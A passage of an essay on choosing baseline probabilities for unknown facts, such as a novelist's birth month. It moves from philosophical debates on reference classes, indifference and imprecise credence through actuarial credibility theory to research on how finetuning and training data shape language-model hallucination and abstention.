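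Hájek thinks half of the problem goes away if we take conditional probability as basic. Textbooks normally start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones as a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). On Hájek's view, "the probability that Alfred didn't pay" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris" without a starting point. The probability is 0.99 given that he was in the stands, and 0.1 given that he was a scout in the stands. These figures no longer contradict each other, but we still have to choose one to act on, and Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't tell us which.

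A natural answer is to use everything we know about Alfred, which takes us back to the Canadian former scouts. The fraction of them who didn't pay could be 0, 1/3 or 1/2. If we give these three possibilities equal weight, the average is 0.28. However, the fraction is 0 whether one or two of them paid, as long as none failed to. If we count those two cases separately, there are four possibilities and the average falls to 0.21. Neither way of counting is obviously more neutral.

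### Equal odds and the cube factory

The principle of indifference requires us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. It is attractive because it needs no statistics, and so no reference class, but it does need a list of possibilities. The list for birth months is obvious, but for the novelist's native language we could list either languages or language families. If there are 7,000 languages in 200 families, a language that is the only member of its family gets a probability of 1/7,000 on the first list and 1/200 on the second.

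A continuous quantity may have no natural list of possibilities. Bas van Fraassen gives an example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about its output. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre?

| Quantity we treat as uniform | Full range | Range for sides up to 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
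| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

Asking whether a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is the same as asking whether each face is at most 1 square centimetre or its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre. If we know nothing about the factory that made the cube, we have no more reason to spread the probability evenly over lengths than over areas or volumes.

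Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes recommended spreading the probability for an unknown size evenly over its logarithm. Squaring or cubing a length only multiplies its logarithm by two or three, so length, area and volume then agree. If the smallest possible side is a centimetres, the answer is

P(side ≤ 1) = 1 − ln 2 / ln(2/a)

This replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because the story about the factory doesn't give a smallest side. The probability is 0.70 if the smallest side is 0.2 centimetres and 0.85 if it is 0.02, and it approaches 1 as the smallest side shrinks towards zero.

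Roger White defends the principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). He argues that the contradiction is already present before anyone assigns numbers, and uses a square that is at most 2 feet wide:

1. We seem to have no more reason to think it is under 1 foot wide than to think it is between 1 and 2 feet wide.
2. We also seem to have no more reason to think its area is under 1 square foot than to think it is between 1 and 2 square feet.
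3. Being under 1 foot wide is the same as having an area under 1 square foot. So our evidence should support "between 1 and 2 feet wide" exactly as well as "between 1 and 2 square feet".
4. But a square between 1 and 2 feet wide has an area between 1 and 4 square feet. That includes everything between 1 and 2 square feet and a good deal more.

White concludes that at least one of the judgements in steps 1 and 2 is false, although we may not know which. If so, the principle is safe, but people can apply it only where they can recognise that the evidence really is balanced. That makes it little help to someone who turned to it because they had almost no evidence.

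Venn made a similar complaint about Laplace's rule of succession. The usual derivation starts with a bag of balls and treats every possible proportion of white ones as equally likely. If all n balls drawn so far are white, the probability that the next one is white is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, and Venn objected that its supporters had tacitly assumed that the universe is built like a bag of balls. The formula that Hase and colleagues used to count sentences extends the rule to more than two answers.

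### Ranges of probability

In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), the philosopher James M. Joyce describes an urn full of coins that are black on one side and grey on the other. The factory that made them can give a coin any bias, and we know nothing about the mix of biases in the urn. How confident should we be that a coin drawn at random will land black?

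If we treat every bias as equally likely, the probability of black is 1/2. But that assumption also commits us to exact probabilities on many other questions. In 100 tosses of the coin, every number of blacks from 0 to 100 becomes equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 is exactly 17/101, very slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce finds it bizarre to hold such a precise opinion about a coin we know nothing about.

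He instead represents the person's belief as a set of probability functions, one for every distribution of biases that the evidence allows. The probabilities these functions give for the next toss cover the whole range between 0 and 1. For a coin known to be fair, they all give 1/2. A single number would be 1/2 in both cases and wouldn't show the difference in evidence.

White's objection uses a game. Suppose you have no idea whether a statement p is true, so your probability for it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether p is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't see which side is heads, then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. You toss the coin and it lands with "p" facing up.

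The coin has now landed heads if and only if p is true, so you must give both statements the same probability. Before the toss, your probability for heads was 1/2. Seeing "p" is no evidence about p, because "p" would come up half the time whether p was true or false, so your range for p should stay the same. Your probability for heads must then spread from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the coin had landed on "not p". You therefore know before tossing a fair coin that you will soon have no opinion about how it landed. White considers this absurd and prefers a precise 1/2 for p.

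Joyce replies that the spread, which philosophers call dilation, is correct. If a function in the set gives p a probability of x, it gives heads a probability of x after "p" comes up and 1 − x after "not p" comes up. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the average is still 1/2 and the function has changed consistently. Once you see the result, whether the coin landed heads depends on whether p is true, which you know nothing about, so knowing that the coin is fair no longer settles how likely heads is. I find this a convincing defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't remove the practical problem.

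Someone who takes a bet only when it is favorable under every function in the set would accept good odds on heads before looking at the coin and refuse the same odds afterwards.

Wide ranges can also make learning impossible. Suppose the coin lands black 90 times in 100 tosses. If the set contains every possible starting distribution, it includes some that favoured grey so strongly that they still give black a probability near 0. The range therefore remains 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. Peter Walley's remedy was to limit how much the starting distributions can count, by treating them as s imaginary tosses with any split between black and grey. After n blacks in N tosses, the range is

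n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

With s = 2, 90 blacks in 100 tosses give a range of about 88 to 90 percent. Somebody still has to choose s, and before the first toss the range is 0 to 100 percent for any choice.

### Suspending judgement

A person might decline to take a view at all. Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgement takes more than lacking a belief. Someone who has never heard of the novelist has no belief about whether she was born in March, but they haven't suspended judgement about it. Friedman takes suspension to be an attitude towards a question, here "In which month was she born?" In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) she adds that people who suspend judgement on a question treat it as open and are, at least in a minimal sense, inquiring into it.

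Friedman argues in *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013) that suspending judgement on a statement is different from giving it a probability near 1/2, partly because of what happens when we combine statements. If we have no evidence about ten unrelated statements and give each a probability of 1/2, the probability that all ten are true is 1/1,024, and the probability that at least one is true is 1,023/1,024. If suspension required a probability near 1/2, we would have to disbelieve that all ten are true and believe that at least one is, despite having no evidence about any of them. Friedman thinks we could reasonably suspend judgement on both, so suspension must be compatible with very high and very low probabilities. A critic could answer that we do have grounds for doubting that all ten are true, because long strings of guesses rarely turn out to be entirely true.

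The probability that someone was born in March is about 8 percent, far from 50 percent, yet a person with no further information would normally leave the question open. A fair coin has exactly a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we can know that as firmly as we know anything about coins.

Bolinger reaches a compatible view by asking when a high probability justifies treating a question as closed. In her version of the original rodeo, only 25 of 500 spectators paid, so each is 95 percent likely not to have paid. She argues that a court still shouldn't fine Alfred on that evidence alone. She also argues that a court shouldn't hold a bus company liable for an accident merely because the company owns 90 percent of the buses in town, although the court could rely on a witness who is right 80 percent of the time. On her account, accepting a statement means dismissing the possibility that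 it is false, which is justified only if the evidence is strong enough to rule that out or a mistake would do little enough harm. Someone can have a high degree of belief in a statement and still look for more evidence.

Suspending judgment therefore doesn't remove the need for a probability. A publisher who wants to send the novelist a birthday card can consider the date of the birthday entirely open and still need the odds to decide when to post the card.

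### What the rules require of someone setting a baseline

The person who sets the baseline belief supplies a different input for each rule. The results below use the invented birth figures for the novelist's country.

| Rule | What the person has to supply | Result for September |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest reliable class | A standard for reliable statistics, and a way to exclude contrived classes | 10%, if the village sample is too small |
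| Broadest homogeneous class | Traits to test, and enough records to test them | 10%, unless a known trait changes the pattern |
| Conditional probability as basic | A list of the information to condition on | 10%, given her country |
| Equal odds | A list of options, and a reason to treat them alike | 8.3% |
| Range | The classes or starting distributions to allow | 8.3% to 10%, if those are the only two candidates |
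| Suspended judgement | A decision that the question is open | No verdict, and any of the figures above for the odds |

Hájek's proposal is the easiest to combine with the others, since anyone can state what a probability is conditional on, however they chose the comparison group. Two people who assign September probabilities of 8.3 and 10 percent may simply be conditioning on different information. Giving a range is worth the trouble when several comparison groups seem equally defensible and their frequencies are far apart.

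Equal odds need the most caution, since they are nearly right for the novelist's birth month but absurd for her native language.

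## Setting a starting estimate the way insurers do

An insurer may have to quote a price for a bakery that opened last week and has no accident history yet. Actuaries, who calculate insurance rates, have worked for more than a century on how far to trust a short record and what else to rely on. They call their method credibility theory.

### Blending a record with an outside estimate

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for trainee actuaries, give the basic formula:

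estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × outside estimate

Z is the weight given to the record, a number from 0 to 1 that measures the record's credibility. The outside estimate, which actuaries call the complement of credibility, gets the remaining weight, 1 − Z.

Their first example is insurance for injuries at work. Recent claims suggest that carpenters should pay $5 per $100 of payroll, but the current rate is $10. To find a rate in between, an actuary needs Z, and a common formula for it is

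Z = N / (N + K)

N is the amount of data in the record, and K sets how much data the record needs before it counts for much. If N is 10 and K is 15 (both invented), Z is 0.4 and the new rate is 0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $10 = $8. If the outside estimate were $20 instead of $10, the same record would give a new rate of $14. With no record, N and Z are both 0, so the new rate equals the outside estimate.

K is a ratio of two variances:

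K = average variance within risks / variance between risks

A risk here is any person, business or group that an insurer covers. The variance within risks measures how much one risk's results change by chance from one period to the next, while the variance between risks measures how far apart the risks' long-run averages are. When risks are nearly alike, an unusual record is probably luck, so K is large and the record gets little weight.

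Mahler and Dean illustrate this with 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. A friend picks one at random, rolls it and tells you the result, and you have to estimate the next roll of the same die. The average roll across all the dice is 3. The variance within dice averages 2.15 and the variance between them is 0.45, so K is about 4.8. A single roll therefore gets a weight of 17 percent, and a roll of 5 raises the estimate only from 3 to 3.35. Ten rolls would get a weight of 68 percent.

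The formula doesn't always make full use of an observation. After a roll of 8, it gives an estimate of 3.87, although only an eight-sided die can roll an 8, and those average 4.5. Mahler and Dean explain that the formula is the best straight-line approximation to the answers from Bayes's theorem. It's usually close, but it can't change sharply when one observation is conclusive.

We can use it on the novelist's village, where 4 of 20 sampled births were in September, compared with 10 percent in her country. The variance within a village is about 0.09, because each birth either is or isn't in September. Suppose the true September shares of different villages have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then K is about 900, the village sample gets a weight of 2 percent, and the blended estimate is 10.2 percent. If the standard deviation is 5 points, K is 35, the weight is 36 percent, and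 the estimate is 13.6 percent. We can't tell from these 20 births which standard deviation is right, so we need records from many villages.

Many insurers use an older rule for Z, which gives a record full weight once it contains enough claims. A common threshold is 1,082 claims, at which the count has a 90 percent chance of falling within 5 percent of its expected value. With fewer claims, Z is the square root of the fraction of the threshold reached, so about 173 claims get a weight of 0.4. The rule doesn't account for the quality of the outside estimate, so a record of 173 claims gets the same weight whether the alternative is excellent data from a similar business or a guess.

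### Pricing what has not happened yet

Credibility theory grew out of a shortage of data. According to Goldman's *Bayes' Gift*, a history of actuaries' use of Bayes's theorem, between 1911 and 1920 American states began requiring employers to insure their workers, when there were few records of injuries. In 1918 a committee under Albert Whitney recommended combining each employer's record with the experience of the wider industry. In *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, Longley-Cook traces the formula N/(N + K) to Whitney's 1918 paper.

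Longley-Cook also quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey on how insurers price a new kind of cover. Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, start with different opinions about the rate but always agree on one, which they soon think of as right. When claims come in, they ask how much to change the existing rate, rather than what the rate should have been. Bailey thought this sensible and complained that the statistics textbooks of the time treated prior knowledge as worthless. According to Goldman, he also objected to the standard method of maximum likelihood because it assigns zero probability to events that have never occurred. Many businesses go years without a claim, and an insurer who charged them nothing for the risk would eventually lose money.

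Longley-Cook faced an extreme case of this. At a Christmas party in 1954, the head of the Insurance Company of North America asked him how likely it was that two passenger planes would collide in mid-air. As far as Longley-Cook knew, it had never happened. He found data on airline accidents in general, and in January 1955 he wrote that the company could reasonably expect between 0 and 4 collisions over the next ten years. He also advised buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. On 30 June 1956, two airliners crashed in the Grand Canyon collision, which killed 128 people according to PropertyCasualty360 (2008). Goldman records another collision four years later.

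*Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (2015) approaches the same question without the accident data. It treats each year as a trial with an unknown probability of a collision and initially assumes that every value of that probability is equally likely. After five years without a collision, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/7 for the next year. The same assumptions imply a 94 percent chance that between 0 and 4 of the next ten years will include a collision, which is close to Longley-Cook's estimate.

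I don't find the agreement very reassuring. The credibility formula gives 1/7 when the record is zero, its weight is 5/7 and the outside estimate is 1/2. The calculation therefore starts by assuming that a collision is as likely as not in any given year. Nobody had evidence for that, whereas Longley-Cook's figures on other airline accidents were at least evidence about aviation. The result also depends on the unit of time. If we count months instead of years and allow at most one collision in each period, the expected number over ten years rises from 1.4 to 1.9.

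Albert Madansky and Fred Iklé used related accidents in a similar way at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Nobody had ever set off a hydrogen bomb by accident, but Madansky found a list of serious accidents involving unarmed nuclear weapons. Goldman illustrates the reasoning with a one-in-a-million chance per opportunity, which adds up to about 1 percent over 10,000 opportunities. In 1958 Madansky and Iklé's work persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who was in charge of the bombers, to adopt new precautions.

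### Choosing the outside estimate

The less data an insurer has, the more the rate depends on the outside estimate. Boor, in *The Complement of Credibility*, proposes six criteria for choosing one:

- It should predict next year's average claims accurately.
- It should be unbiased, so that over many estimates it is neither too high nor too low.
- Its errors should be independent of the errors in the insurer's own record.
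- The data should be available.
- It should be easy to compute.
- It should have a relationship to the risk that the insurer can explain.

Boor gives a formula for the error that remains after the best possible blend. If τ₁² is the average squared error of the record, τ₂² is that of the outside estimate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the blend has an average squared error of

τ₁² τ₂² (1 − ρ²) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂)

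Swapping τ₁ and τ₂ makes no difference, so the accuracy of the outside estimate matters exactly as much as the accuracy of the record. Blending also helps more when their errors are less correlated. If both estimates have a squared error of 1, blending them reduces it to 0.5 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.75 when the correlation is 0.5.

The simplest outside estimate is the average for a larger group. In Boor's example, a class of customers cost $50 per unit of cover last year. The classes most like it averaged $55, and the whole business averaged $68. The $68 comes from more data, so chance affects it less, but Boor judges it to be about $15 too high for this class and chooses $55. He rejects the class's own three-year average of $64 because it is too closely tied to the one-year figure it would supplement. The choice between $55 and $68 is much like the one philosophers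 face between a narrow reference class and a broad one, except that the insurer can give some weight to both.

An insurer can also base its starting estimate on a related class of business. Boor imagines a company that insures many art stores but very few picture-framing shops. Framing shops are like art stores with added wood and sawdust, so an actuary might start with the fire rate for art stores and add 10 percent of the difference between that rate and the rate for lumberyards. If art stores pay $1 and lumberyards pay $4, framing shops would pay $1.30 (my figures). The method is easy to explain to a shop owner, though the 10 percent is a guess.

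Frank Harwayne's method uses the cost of the same class in other states and corrects for general differences between the states. Boor works through an example in which a class costs $3.67 per unit in state T and $2.22 in state U. Without the correction, the average weighted by the amount of cover in each state would be $3.13. But T is expensive for every class. If it had the same mix of classes as the insurer's own state, S, its overall average would be $3.88, compared with $2.86 in S. Harwayne therefore multiplies T's figure by 2.86/3.88 to get $2.70. Correcting U's figure in the same way gives $1.86, and the weighted average falls to $2.39. Boor rates the method highly for accuracy and lack of bias, but it takes more work and is harder to explain.

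Feldblum's discussion of *The Complement of Credibility* describes the mistake that Harwayne's method corrected. When states first introduced compulsory insurance for workplace injuries, actuaries took rates from Massachusetts, one of the first states to have it, and adjusted them for differences in benefits. If Massachusetts paid two-thirds of an injured worker's wages and another state paid 60 percent, they multiplied its rates by 0.9. They spent months on these adjustments, but later claims showed they were wrong. In Feldblum's illustration, one state's costs should have been 25 percent higher than another's but were 15 percent lower. The written rules left out influences that were hard to measure, such as how often lawyers became involved. Harwayne measured the combined effect of these influences from each state's actual claims, without trying to list them, and assumed that it was the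 same for every class.

Feldblum's main point is that nobody can choose the outside estimate before deciding what the blending is for. He distinguishes four purposes:

| Purpose | Suitable outside estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeping rates from swinging | The current rate, adjusted for inflation and other known changes |
| Standing in for older records | The rate those records supported, even if a regulator approved less |
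| Predicting claims accurately | Any accurate and unbiased data, weighted by how well they predict |
| Setting a competitive price | Competitors' rates, adjusted for differences in their customers |

He shows how much this matters with a deliberately absurd case. A regulator has no information about a new kind of insurance that pays out up to $1,000, so it draws a random number, $670, as the expected cost. After five years, a small number of claims gives an estimate of $245. If the aim is accuracy, the new figure should be $245, because the random number was never evidence. If the aim is to keep rates stable and the claims have a credibility of 40 percent, the new figure is $500. An arbitrary starting number can influence rates for years because customers are used to it.

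Feldblum also argues that Boor's criterion of independence matters much more when the record may be unrepresentative than when it is merely small. Suppose an insurer covers only five businesses of a certain type in one state. They may all be unusually careful, in which case their rates from earlier years would be unrepresentative too, so the insurer needs data on other businesses. With 500 drivers, the main worry is a lucky or unlucky year, and data from earlier years for similar drivers is a reasonable remedy.

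### When an accurate class is not allowed

American law traditionally requires that insurance rates not be "unfairly discriminatory". Boor reports that most actuaries take this to mean unbiased, and that many consider a rate fair by definition if it truly reflects the probable claims of a class. European law doesn't accept that definition of fairness for rates based on sex.

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states keep differences where "relevant and accurate" data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used this exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December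 2012. The court reasoned that the directive treats men and women as being in comparable situations for insurance, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim. This objection applied even when the data were accurate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that the ruling applies only to new contracts and doesn't restrict the use of age or disability. Insurers can also use a factor that is correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right, and they can still use sex to estimate their total costs. Suppose men cost an insurer €120 a year on average and women cost €80. If 70 percent of its customers are men, the insurer can calculate that it needs an average of €108 per customer, but it can't charge a man more than a woman because of his sex.

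### A model with no record

None of these sources discusses what a language model should believe, so the comparison is my own inference. A model that was never taught the novelist's birth month is like an insurer with no claims record. Z is 0, and the model's baseline belief is whatever outside estimate somebody gave it, deliberately or not.

The sentence-counting formula that Hase and colleagues used to calculate correct beliefs is a credibility formula. For birth months, its outside estimate is 1/12 and its K is 12. In the earlier example, the 36 sentences giving March have a Z of 36/48, or 0.75, and deleting them all reduces Z to 0. A developer who prefers her country's pattern can replace 1/12 with the national figure for each month and keep the rest of the formula. Unlearning then means removing the weight of the record and, separately, choosing the estimate the model falls back on.

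Boor's criterion of independence becomes stricter when the aim is to forget, because the outside estimate shouldn't contain the deleted fact. One writer makes almost no difference to her whole country's birth statistics, but suppose the comparison group is four writers from her village, including her. If she is the only one born in March, the group's 25 percent probability for March comes entirely from her. The developer has to leave her out before calculating the figure.

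Feldblum's point about purpose also applies to models. A developer who wants accurate guesses should use the best available statistics, while one who mainly wants answers to stay the same between versions might keep the old baseline. The Test-Achats ruling, though about premiums, shows that the most predictive comparison group may be unacceptable. If a user asks whether a named person has a criminal record, a developer may not want the model to guess from the person's sex or ethnicity, even if the group statistics are correct. The model could still give those statistics to someone who asks about the group.

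The comparison is weaker when it comes to mistakes. Bailey argued that insurers, who set thousands of rates, can accept errors in individual rates as long as a group of rates is unbiased overall. An insurer that overcharges one bakery and undercharges another can still collect the right total, but a model's false statement about one person doesn't cancel out a false statement about someone else.

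Insurers also correct their rates as later claims come in, which is how the actuaries who borrowed rates from Massachusetts found out they were badly wrong. A model's developer normally gets no later evidence to correct the estimate for the novelist. The developer could test the baseline on other writers from her country whose birth months are known, but this would only show whether it fits those writers as a group. To test it on her, the developer would have to keep a copy of the fact she asked them to delete.

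## Finding out what a model does with unfamiliar questions by default

A model already gives some answer when a user asks for the novelist's birth month, so a developer who sets a target for that answer has to change the model's existing behavior. The question is unfamiliar, meaning the model didn't learn the answer in pretraining. How a model responds to such questions depends heavily on its finetuning examples, even if the developers chose those examples for other reasons.

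### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how this happens. Finetuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its replies are from what the developer wants. On a familiar question, the model can reduce the loss by connecting the question to something it already knows. On an unfamiliar one it has little to connect, but it can still learn what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues call the best such strategy an intelligent "blind guess":

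P_unf(y) = the distribution P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), s_i), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples

Here y is a possible answer, L is the loss, and s_i is the training signal for example i, which can be a target answer or a rule for giving rewards. P(y) doesn't depend on the question, so the blind guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues predicted that as questions became less familiar, a finetuned model's answers would move closer to this guess.

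When a model is trained on written answers, the usual loss is −ln P(answer), and the fixed distribution with the smallest total loss matches the frequencies of the answers. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives 25 percent to each of four letters has an average loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Giving 50 percent each to B and C reduces it to ln 2, or 0.69, and no other fixed distribution does better.

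The same reasoning should apply to the novelist. If a finetuning set contains 200 questions about the birth months of obscure writers, and the true answer to 40 of them is September, the blind guess puts 20 percent on September, whatever country the writer is from. The finetuning set would then serve as the novelist's reference class, although nobody picked it for that purpose.

### Changing the labels and the rewards

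Kang and colleagues tested their prediction on Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, and TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers. They measured familiarity by testing the model on each question before finetuning. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 percent. They then finetuned copies of the model on different sets of answers.

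| Questions | Answers in the finetuning data | As test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | All four letters equally often | Approached 25% on each letter |
| MMLU | Half B and half C for unfamiliar questions, all four letters equally often for familiar ones | Approached 50% on B and 50% on C |
| TriviaQA | The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for familiar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
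| TriviaQA | As many "I don't know" labels, but spread over questions regardless of familiarity | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

Both MMLU models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. The preference for B and C is strong evidence for the blind guess, because it is unrelated to the content of the questions. The last two TriviaQA models were trained on equally many abstentions, but only one learned to abstain when it lacked the answer. Adding "I don't know" to random examples makes a model abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it can't answer.

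Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives rewards. They let the model abstain and compared two reward rules. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 under one rule and 0 under the other. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so on average it earns

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

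A random guess has an expected score above −3, the score for abstaining under the first rule, but below 0, the score for abstaining under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first rule increasingly guessed at random, while the one trained under the second increasingly abstained. A blind guess on TriviaQA is almost never right, so its expected score is barely above −3, but guessing is still better than abstaining under the first rule. The scoring rule therefore determines how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining. Under the second rule, it must be more than 60 percent confident.

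Developers often train a reward model to judge answers, since checking every answer by hand is too expensive. Reward models make blind guesses too. When all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, and when they were all wrong, it gave low scores. Kang and colleagues used this to build a cautious reward model for finetuning a model that writes biographies and plot summaries. With it, 64 percent of the facts in biographies were true, up from 53 percent with an ordinary reward model and 47 percent with no reinforcement learning. For plots the figures were 80, 54 and 45 percent. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model without reinforcement learning invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films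 featuring puppets.

The experiments show clearly that finetuning labels can control the default, but they used one small model finetuned for narrow tasks. The theory also describes questions about which the model knows nothing, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when the model has partial knowledge. Their MMLU cutoff counts some of these partly known questions as unfamiliar, including those where the model assigns the correct letter a probability of 60 percent and so knows much more than a guesser.

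### When the model learns the unfamiliar facts anyway

Guessing blindly helps the model because unfamiliar answers are hard to learn. A model can memorise them with enough repetition, but it may then lose answers it used to know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned small models on 8,000 questions the models could already answer and 8,000 they couldn't. Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the question format in the first one or two passes, when its accuracy on other familiar questions peaked at 93 percent. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model memorised the new facts, but it stayed stable when Kaplan and colleagues left those facts out.

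One possible explanation, close to Kang's, is that training on questions the model can't answer teaches it to produce answers regardless of what it knows. If so, the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about things with realistic names and facts about things with random codes for names. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. After learning that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about things with similar names.

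This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, who measured answers to unfamiliar questions rather than familiar ones. But a developer who fills gaps in a model's knowledge by finetuning on the missing answers may create errors about people the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of these errors by updating only the attention layers, which pass information between parts of the text. The model then learned the format but only 1 percent of the new facts, and kept 93 percent accuracy on familiar questions. That could suit a developer who wants to teach a way of answering without teaching any facts.

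### Estimating how much the training text left out

It also helps to know how common unfamiliar questions will be. Nobody can count the facts that are missing from a text, but a method due to Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates their share from the items that appear exactly once:

chance that the next item is new ≈ number of items that appear once / total number of observations

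The reason is that an observation removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one. It is new to the rest of the sample exactly when its item appears only once in the full sample. If a text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays the text doesn't give.

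Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. A base model that predicts text well gives unseen statements about as much probability in total as they have in real text, which is 20 percent in the example. But it has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20 percent goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

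hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

n is the number of training documents, and s expresses how rare true statements are: there are at least e^s false ones for each of them. With a million documents and δ at 1 percent, the last term is only about 0.6 percentage points. "Miscalibration" has a special meaning here. It compares the probability that a model generates a statement with how often similar statements occur in real text, rather than comparing confidence in an answer with how often the answer is right.

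The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It covers only arbitrary facts, not those that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. It also gives no reason to expect a model to invent book titles, because most real titles appear many times in a large training text.

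Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to questions and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". The new bound subtracts 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For full birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, this is about half a percentage point. For birth months, with 11 wrong answers, it is about 18 points, so even if facts that appear once made up 20 percent of the data, the lower bound on hallucinations would be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues also show that in this case some calibrated model would err on at most about 18.3 percent of the questions, ignoring a term that shrinks as the training text grows. This limit is 20 percent times 11/12, the error rate of guessing evenly among the twelve months.

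The proof assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random with equal odds, so the flat target is correct by assumption. The proof is therefore no basis for choosing between one chance in twelve and the pattern of births in the novelist's country. It also doesn't apply to every finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinations by looking up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replying "I don't know", though it wouldn't be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

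In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that choose each item in a list of film facts based on the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. A rate below 100 percent is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

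Miao and Kearns then finetuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40 percent. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. These figures are for biographies that the models wrote freely. When they asked T5-Small to complete particular facts, its error rate stayed roughly the same as before the repetition. The repetition made the model write more about what it knew, which would do little to help a user who asks about the novelist.

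*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It points out that under this assumption language models could almost never make scientific discoveries, because a discovery is a true statement that was absent from the training data. The paper adds a group of plausible candidates whose probability of being true lies between two limits. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model can expect one discovery for each hallucination among them. In experiments on materials and gene regulation, models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once.

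The correction matters whenever background knowledge helps a model infer a missing fact. The novelist's country almost determines her native language, so a model needn't give many wrong answers about native languages even if a high share of them are mentioned only once in the text. Background knowledge barely helps with her birth month, so the original assumption is nearly right in that case.

### A default refusal that a familiar name can switch off

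*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) looks for the cause of these behaviours inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older models. It traces how the model decides whether to answer a question about a person, using features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about the invented name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

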